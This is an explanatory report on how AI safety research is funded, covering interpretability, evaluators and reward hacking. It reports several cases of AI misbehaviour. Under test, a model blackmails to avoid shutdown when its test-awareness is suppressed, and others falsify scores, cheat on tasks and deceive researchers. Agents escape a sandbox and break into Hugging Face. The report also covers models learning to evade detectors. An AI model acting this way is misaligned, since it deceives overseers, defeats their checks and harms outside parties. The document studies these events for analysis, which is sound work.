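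Explainable AI is an older field with its own funders. Its usual aim is to show people which inputs led to a decision, such as the missed payments behind a refused loan. Software can often identify these inputs by changing them and recording how the output changes, without looking inside the model. Lenders had legal reasons to want such explanations, and DARPA ran a research programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Fiddler AI, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy in 2026, started in this market. Money spent on explainable AI is therefore poor evidence of demand for Olah's kind of research, which aims to work out what a network is computing.

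### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah's team described networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of a bridge. A circuit is a group of connected features that together compute something. In the image classifier the team studied at OpenAI, for example, a car detector activated when earlier neurons detected windows at the top of an image and wheels at the bottom.

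This would be fairly easy to map if every neuron represented one feature, but many represent several. One neuron in the same classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

Suppose a network has one neuron left over for two concepts, cats and cars. Let *cat* be 1 if a text mentions a cat and 0 if it does not, define *car* in the same way, and let the neuron's activation be

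*h* = *cat* − *car*.

A later layer can read a positive *h* as a cat and a negative *h* as a car. This fails only when a text mentions both, because *h* is then 0 and the network misses both. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, both appear in 100 texts out of a million, so the shared neuron misses 200 mentions. A neuron that represented only cats would miss all 10,000 mentions of cars. Sharing a neuron helps here because the concepts are rare. If each appeared in half of all texts, both arrangements would miss the same number of mentions. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks pack features together in this way when the features are rare.

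The price is that a person who looks at the neuron sees it respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, simpler network that takes the model's activations *x*, converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, none of them negative, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

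where *x̂* is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for using features. In the example, a text about a car gives *h* = −1. The autoencoder could rebuild this with a cat strength of 0 and a car strength of 1, or with 2 and 3, since both pairs differ by one. The first costs λ and the second 5λ, so the penalty pushes training towards the answer that uses one concept. In a real model, *x* contains thousands of numbers and *f* may contain millions. Researchers, or another language model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

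### Impressive features, disappointing tests

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many understandable features from a single-layer language model. About eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it far above its normal strength, the model began describing itself as the bridge. Willison (2024) picked out several features related to flattery, including one for sarcastic praise.

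The bridge experiment showed that at least some features affect what a model writes. But the catalogue was incomplete. The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. About 65% of the 34 million features stayed inactive throughout the sample they checked. They expected that finding all of a model's features would take much more computing than training the model. A company would pay for that much computing only if it brought a large benefit that cheaper methods couldn't provide.

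In 2025 two groups tested for such a benefit. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that were missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe, like the first check in Anthropic's classifiers, was almost perfect even on these unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

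In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders would help someone who already had the standard tools. For each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods made the results slightly worse when training data was plentiful, and on average did not help when data was scarce or unbalanced. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two results are not fully independent.

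The DeepMind team did find the autoencoders useful for debugging, because they revealed formatting quirks, such as prompts that ended in brackets, that a probe could have used to distinguish harmful from harmless requests without learning anything about harm. Even so, the team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

Another 2025 result, from a benchmark called AxBench, now looks less clear. Autoencoders did worse than simple methods at steering, which means changing a model's output by adjusting its activations. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute. Bad choices of feature may therefore explain much of the earlier failure. But a supervised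 procedure needs researchers to specify the concepts in advance, and part of the appeal of autoencoders was that they might reveal concepts nobody had thought to search for.

For companies, the more useful finding was that plain probes worked so well. This surprised Smith and colleagues, who expected that developers could already use probes to monitor advanced models cheaply. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers use probes in this way. Linear probes are one of the field's simplest tools and have produced its clearest commercial success. Researchers had been using them on neural networks since at least 2016, years before they trained autoencoders on language models.

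### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different way to look inside a model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens measures how a tiny change to an activation in one layer would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated

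*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>layer</sub>

over a thousand prompts, where *h*<sub>layer</sub> is the activation in that layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the activation from which the model reads off its next word. Averaging removes the part an activation plays in one particular sentence and leaves its general tendency to bring up a word. To use the lens, a researcher multiplies an activation by *J* and applies the model's usual final step, which gives a ranked list of words.

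Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The researchers' lens showed "spider" partway through the network, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In other experiments, they removed the most active of these word patterns. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

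Anthropic also applied the lens to safety tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns behind these and similar words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it wrote the false numbers.

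A lens like this could help a developer find faults before customers do, so it has some private return. Outsiders can use it too because Anthropic released the code. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and someone still has to interpret the words it lists. Anthropic's researchers carried out most of the experiments on Anthropic's own models, although Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of them on an open model for Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

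### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Ho and Balsam had built a recruitment start-up, and McGrath had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) presented the product as a way for developers to debug and edit their models without expensive retraining. Goodfire's next two funding rounds were much larger than the seed round.

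| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools for debugging and editing models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform that gives access to a model's internals |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | A "model design environment" for training, monitoring and scientific discovery |

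Some of this money came from outside ordinary venture capital. Anthropic took part in the second round, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the investment as support for responsible AI development in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Juniper Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI safety, joined the first and third rounds. But most of the named investors were general technology funds, so Goodfire is a reasonable marker of commercial uptake.

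Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two things the company sells. One is help with building and monitoring models. Its main example is a language model whose rate of hallucinations, or made-up statements, Goodfire cut by half. The other is scientific discovery, in which Goodfire tries to extract patterns that a model trained on biological data may have learned but biologists don't know about. McGrath had earlier co-written a paper on extracting new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster. Goodfire has since worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model of DNA. With the company Prima Mente, it studied the internals of a model of the epigenome, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active, and reported a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire calls this the first major finding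 in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

Goodfire reported these results itself. It names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic as partners, and the host of *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of its founders, mentions "blue-chip customers". None of Goodfire's three funding announcements gives a revenue figure. The third round valued the company at $1.25 billion, but a valuation reflects what investors expect. Ignoring the time value of money, a 10% chance of owning a company worth $12.5 billion, and otherwise nothing, is worth $1.25 billion. Investors could therefore be right to pay that price even if interpretability will probably never make much money.

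Nanda doubted that the developers of the most advanced models would become important customers for Goodfire. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) and the discussion below it, he pointed out that there were only about five of them. Goodfire could not fit a method to their models and computing systems for them, so they would have to do it themselves, and in the process they would learn to do without Goodfire. He did not expect a laboratory to pay more than about $25 million, his upper estimate of the cost of rediscovering the work. This is Teece's argument about complementary assets, with Goodfire in EMI's position. Nanda thought companies that adapt open models would be better customers, because there are more of them and they have less expertise.

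One critic replied that he still could not see where investors expected more than $1.2 billion in profits to come from, other than helping to train the most advanced models. Nanda, also somewhat puzzled, suggested that reliable scientific discoveries might be lucrative and that some investors will bet on an exciting idea without much of a business plan. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had apparently impressed many investors.

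### The rocket analogy

In 2024, before most of this investment, a forum post argued that commercial incentives already explained why so many alignment researchers worked on interpretability. The author compared them to scientists on the Apollo programme. At the peak of the space race, the United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on it, and a rocket that can land on a chosen part of the Moon uses much the same technology as one that can hit a Soviet city. Similarly, a tool that shows how a network works could show a company where the network is inefficient. Researchers might believe they were making AI safer while they built tools for making it more capable, a side effect known as a capability externality. The author's example was Hyena, a faster alternative to part of the standard language-model design. Its developers had used tests from interpretability research.

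Commenters who knew the field mostly disagreed about the cause. One thought that interpretability had not yet led to any major capabilities advance that would not have happened otherwise, and that researchers chose it because it offered well-defined projects and quick feedback, whereas other alignment problems could be miserable to work on. Another thought it was commercially valuable because its projects teach the skills of an ordinary machine-learning engineer, so young researchers can later move to well-paid jobs and companies can more easily judge whom to hire. A third was sceptical that Anthropic or DeepMind funded such research mainly to recruit engineers. The Apollo analogy is also imperfect, because less than half of the programme's budget went on launch vehicles and NASA often started from rockets that the military had already designed.

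One participant argued that Olah's explanations had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks and had probably improved their work on capabilities, much as a good linear algebra textbook improves research without leading to any particular invention. The reply was that companies neglect exactly this kind of benefit. In the terms of the static rule, such an explanation has a large *B* because every engineer in the industry can use it, but the firm that paid for it captures a very small *a*. If interpretability helps capabilities mainly in this way, companies will fund too little of it, and something else must explain its popularity.

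The two positions apply to different work. A probe that cheaply filters one company's traffic has a high *a*, and companies now build such probes for their own use. A clear explanation of why networks pack features together benefits everyone, including competitors. By the time of the debate, interpretability made up a substantial share of the safety papers AI companies published, so they were also paying for some work that benefits competitors, perhaps for reputation, recruitment or safety.

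### The dispute over intentional design

Goodfire's newer plans raised the question of capabilities again, more sharply. In February 2026, McGrath described a method called intentional design in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model normally learns everything in a training example, so a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. Each step of training follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model would make the example more likely. Goodfire compares this gradient with every feature an autoencoder has found, gives more weight to the most active features, and averages over the text. This produces a labelled list of what the model is about to learn, which a developer could use to keep the improvement in maths without the pirate speech.

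Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model finds another way to represent the same thing. McGrath concludes that a good method must avoid pushing against what training teaches, a principle Goodfire calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates gradients). The hallucination project used a simpler design, in which a probe checked for signs of made-up statements and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe read a copy of the model that training did not alter, so the model being trained could not raise its reward merely by rearranging its own activations. McGrath reports that the improvement held through billions of tokens of training and that the probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model.

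Some safety researchers call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". They fear that a model penalised whenever a detector flags it may learn to evade the detector and keep the bad behaviour. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers in every 1,000 and a probe catches 90 of them. After training against the probe, the model gives 1,000 more answers and the probe catches 45 false ones. The model may now give only 50 false answers, with the probe still catching 90% of them, or it may still give 100, with the probe catching only 45%. The probe's count is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a separate check that played no part in training. The critics wanted to reserve interpretability for that purpose.

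Hallucinations are a relatively favourable test case, because people can look up whether a statement is true. They have no such way to check whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test, so evidence from inside the model might be the only independent check. Losing that evidence would matter much more than it would for hallucinations.

Nanda defended the research, though he was unsure whether companies should ever use it on their most advanced models. He argued that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that experiments are needed to find out whether internal signals are more fragile than the others. Internal signals might also let developers reward something that is hard to see in the output, such as acting for the right reasons. He was more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, since these might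 eventually produce a model that no probe can read. He also argued that interpretability was not yet a dependable test that needed protecting. In February 2026 he did not trust any existing lie detector, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its pre-release reports experimental. The Jacobian lens, which came five months later, somewhat weakens that last point.

In the discussion, Nanda noted that ordinary reward models are much like probes, since they calculate a score from a network's final activations. Developers have trained against them for years without obviously ruining interpretability. The comparison supports Goodfire's use of a frozen copy, but it also suggests that the method could have the same problem Stiennon and colleagues found when they optimised too hard against a reward model.

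McGrath accepted that using interpretability for training is in real tension with using it for testing, and proposed different tools for each. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as autoencoders, because they run at every step. A final test happens once, so it could use slower methods, including AI agents that investigate a model at length. He admitted that all the proposed solutions were still hypothetical, and that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumptions about how models store information, which limits how independent a second tool can be. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* also defends the general idea only under particular conditions.

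Critics and defenders also disagreed about how soon developers would use these methods in training. Nanda expected the largest developers to avoid them for now because changing their training systems would be a nuisance. One critic thought he could make the changes in a few days. Nanda conceded that using a probe only as a reward would be much easier than the other methods, but still annoying enough that companies would do it only for a significant gain. Another critic expected companies to adopt any technique that improved their products unless somebody had already shown that it taught models to hide things. He thought the seller should have to show that the technique is safe. The incentives support his prediction, because a company that trains on an internal detector gets the better product, while much of the harm from a broken detector would fall on outsiders, including any independent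 auditor who relied on it.

Nanda thought it would be easy to test whether Goodfire's methods taught models to hide bad behaviour. He said that if Goodfire never ran the test, someone else could, and that he would probably give the project to a MATS trainee.

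## Evaluations and reward hacking: demand created by law and by agent failures

Companies adopted RLHF because it improved a product, and they bought defences against hijacked agents because customers wanted protection. Independent checks on how a model behaves when unobserved have no such obvious buyer, but a company may still want them if a law requires them or if an accident has shown the harm that can occur without them.

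### From voluntary tests to legal duties

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause serious harm, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or doing AI research on its own. Two non-profits specialised in them early. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became independent in December 2023. Apollo Research, which started in London, also in 2023, looks mainly for scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

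Companies value test results more once decisions depend on them. In September 2023 METR's team described the basic parts of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits in advance to stricter safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic published such a policy that month. By February 2025 METR had listed safety policies from seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A developer with such a policy needs test results before it can release a model. Evaluations were still a small part of the safety research companies published, though. Delaney and colleagues classed nine of the 80 company safety papers they reviewed from 2022 to mid-2024 as work on evaluations.

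Laws then began to require similar tests. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, far more than almost any evaluation costs. But developers can do much of this testing themselves, which creates jobs inside AI companies rather than customers for outside evaluators. Illinois SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, should give auditors steadier work.

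In September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced that four outside organisations would assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the programme to political pressure, whereas the blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. If ITPro is right, demand for such assessments could fade without any change in the law.

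### Who pays the evaluators

METR still relies on donations. It reports that it has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, although the companies give it extensive free access to their models. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly three times the total of Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood.

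METR needs that much partly because it competes with AI companies for staff. Barnes, METR's founder, explains that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to hire people whom the companies could also employ. Refusing company money makes hiring harder, but an assessment reassures outsiders only if they believe that the company could not buy the result. Donors therefore pay for a service that some of the world's richest companies use. This resembles donations crowding out company funding, except that company funding might make the service less valuable.

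In December 2024, Apollo Research was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). Thirteen months later, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because it saw quickly growing demand and doubted that a non-profit could meet it at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture fund 50Y led an oversubscribed first investment round. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at an independently assessed price and reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission first.

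Apollo raised this money to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents, and philanthropy still pays for some of its research and governance work. By May 2026 it was hiring for the monitoring team in San Francisco and London, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). The investment is therefore better evidence of a market for agent monitoring than for evaluations. Before August 2024, Delaney and colleagues had found no papers from the three leading companies on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy.

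Some research groups work directly for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists work with OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and consulting for the European AI Office.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* combined several of these arrangements in November 2026. The four organisations included Transluce, a non-profit that investigates how AI models behave, and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

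| Organisation | How it is organised | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation with venture investors and some philanthropic support | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Non-profit that relies on donations | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Non-profit that takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
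| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation with venture investors | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

Apollo's part is the largest of those with public staffing figures. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. As thezvi points out, Goodfire's part resembles ordinary contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

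In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the pilots offer much less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

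Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing, must approve the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. A company that invites its own auditors can choose their questions and will tend to choose ones whose answers are useful to it.

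### Reward hacking, from a toy problem to a faulty product

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent for a function that calculates delivery charges, and supplies tests for three orders. The agent could write a function that only recognises those three orders and returns their expected charges. The function would pass every test but fail on any other order.

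*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated reward hacking with a fictional cleaning robot. In December 2016, OpenAI described a real example from a boat-racing game. Its agent circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race, repeatedly hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players. The failure cost almost nothing because no customer was paying for the agent to win races.

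Reward hacking became a more serious commercial problem as developers relied more on automatic checks in training. A program that marks code by running tests rewards whatever passes, including code that works only on the test cases. Training on automatic checks also helped make agents good enough for long jobs, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that these agents are sold on not needing supervision. If an agent does ten hours of work and the customer needs one hour to check it, the customer saves nine hours. If the customer has to look for disguised failures and checking takes six hours, the customer saves only four.

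METR had the same difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its standard measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. A simplified version assumes that the odds of success are

successes / failures = *H* / *t*,

where *t* is the length of the task and *H* is the time horizon. At *t* = *H* the odds are even, and each doubling of the task's length halves them. METR fits a more flexible curve to results from many tasks.

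Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. If the cheating counts as failure, the odds are 5 to 5 and *H* is eight hours. If it counts as success, the odds are 8 to 2 and *H* is 32 hours. METR (2026) found a much larger spread for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 8 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
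| Discard those attempts | 20 hours | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 32 hours | More than 270 hours |

METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Discarding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It cautioned that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

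METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Reward hacking had therefore made METR more dependent on the company it was evaluating. OpenAI also had a legal right to review the report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

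### What the 2026 incidents cost

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigators judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident was therefore close to reward hacking, but this time it harmed another company.

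OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its systems and fixed what they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI barred internet access for this training and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

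OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). In internal tests, however, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These serious safety failings are also serious defects in an agent that customers are supposed to leave unsupervised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

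Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, transferred about 150 engineers in response. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, that comes to $75 million a year, slightly more than METR raised in six months. The total cost of the pauses is harder to estimate because researchers could do other work in the meantime, and a delayed model still earns money later unless customers have gone to a competitor.

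Agent failures may lead to legal costs. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). At one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size, though a court might count violations differently. The larger threat is that the state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered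 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

### Whether the demand lasts

The static funding rule can include accidents. Suppose a safety project costs *c* and lowers the chance of an incident by *q*. An incident would cost the company *L* and do damage *D* to everyone else, and the law makes the company bear a share *k* of that damage. The company funds the project when

*q*(*L* + *kD*) > *c*.

Suppose the project costs $10 million and lowers the chance of an incident by five percentage points, with *L* at $100 million and *D* at $1 billion. If *k* is 20%, the project is worth $15 million to the company, which pays for it. If a weaker law reduces *k* to 5%, the project is worth $7.5 million and the company declines. The company also declines if the law stays the same but managers come to believe, after some years without an incident, that the project lowers the risk by only two points, which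 makes it worth $6 million to them. The expected benefit to the world is $55 million in all three cases.

Two American cases offer partial tests of whether demand for outside evaluation depends on law. In January 2025 Trump revoked an executive order that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. Outside evaluation continued, and METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. This is only weak evidence that demand can survive without a law, because the order had never required outside evaluators, and company policies and the EU's rules remained. California's case is less encouraging, because its governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required annual independent audits from 2026, and the state's 2025 law on advanced AI did not require them. Auditors who had prepared for that market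 would have had to wait for another law.

People may forget an incident faster than laws change. The narrower pilots came about two months after Altman promised employee-like access, and three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired saw the change as a retreat. But an incident can also leave lasting institutions behind. METR's new donations will pay for investigations of future incidents, and Apollo now has investors who want its monitoring tools to sell.

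Everyday reward hacking gives companies a more durable reason to spend, because customers see the problem again each time an agent does a job badly. In one online discussion, a participant called alignment probably the biggest bottleneck on the commercial use of agents. Another thought the same money would usually earn more if spent on making models cheaper or more capable. A company short of cash might well agree, but it would still have to fix faults that made customers leave.

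Customers can complain only about cheating they discover. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. It said it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Transformer reports that Apollo, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, found that it mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor did. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so, and a customer who sees only the finished work could not tell which.

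## Measuring how far an area has moved from philanthropic to corporate funding

Companies now pay for at least part of every research area described so far, but most of the evidence concerns single organisations. Goodfire raised $207 million from investors, and METR raised $71 million from donors. Neither figure shows who pays for the rest of interpretability or evaluation research.

A simple measure for a whole area is the corporate share,

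*S* = *C* / (*C* + *P*),

where *C* is what companies and their investors put into the area over some period and *P* is what philanthropists put in. The inputs can be money, people or papers. Each needs its own *S*, because nobody can add dollars to papers.

Suppose companies spend $2 million a year on an area and donors spend $8 million, so *S* is 20%. Five years later, companies spend $60 million and donors spend $20 million. *S* has risen to 75%, although donors now spend two and a half times as much. *S* would also be 75% if companies spent $6 million and donors cut their spending to $2 million. Because *S* depends only on the ratio of *C* to *P*, checking whether philanthropy has left an area requires looking at *P* itself. Even a fall in *P* doesn't prove crowding out, since donors may have found something more urgent to fund.

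### What companies published

Delaney and colleagues made a useful early count of *C* in papers. They collected research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted it into 11 categories. They found 80 papers:

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
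| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrustworthy AI systems | 0 |

The top four categories account for 86% of the papers. But a company paper doesn't always indicate commercial uptake. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought its history and values might explain this better than the commercial incentives all three companies share.

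The low counts are also uncertain. The search covered the companies' websites and preprints whose titles contained certain safety terms. It missed some of DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI agents, partly because titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of those terms. Each paper could belong to only one category, so a paper that used interpretability to study honesty would add to only one of the two counts. Google Brain's papers didn't qualify until Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, so the merger could add papers to the count without any new research.

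The first version also left out relevant papers because of a programming error, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024. The corrected report still gives 19 interpretability papers in one place and 17 in another. It doesn't include unpublished work, and there is no matching count of donor-funded research. The data therefore provide a baseline for *C* but not a value for *S*.

### Companies, universities and everyone else

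Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six American universities. They started from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies accounted for 383 of these (33%) and the universities for 795.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the companies had 255 papers and the universities 438, and the corporate share rose to 37%.

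Companies wrote 30% of all papers on generative AI but received 60% of the citations. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Citations measure influence rather than input, though, and a single paper can change the total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that the InstructGPT paper, with about 13,000 citations, seemed to be missing from their data. Adding it would increase OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

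These figures compare companies with universities, not with philanthropists. A government agency, a foundation or a company may fund a professor's research. If donors had paid for a fifth of the university safety papers, *P* would be about 88 papers and *S* would be 74%, twice the corporate share in the original comparison.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for research on particular uses and harms of AI products, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. On misinformation, the companies had eight papers and the universities 53. A keyword search misses papers that describe the same problem in other words, so the percentages are rough. But Strauss and colleagues plausibly suggest that so few papers matched because companies hold the records of how people use their products and have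 little reason to publish evidence of harm.

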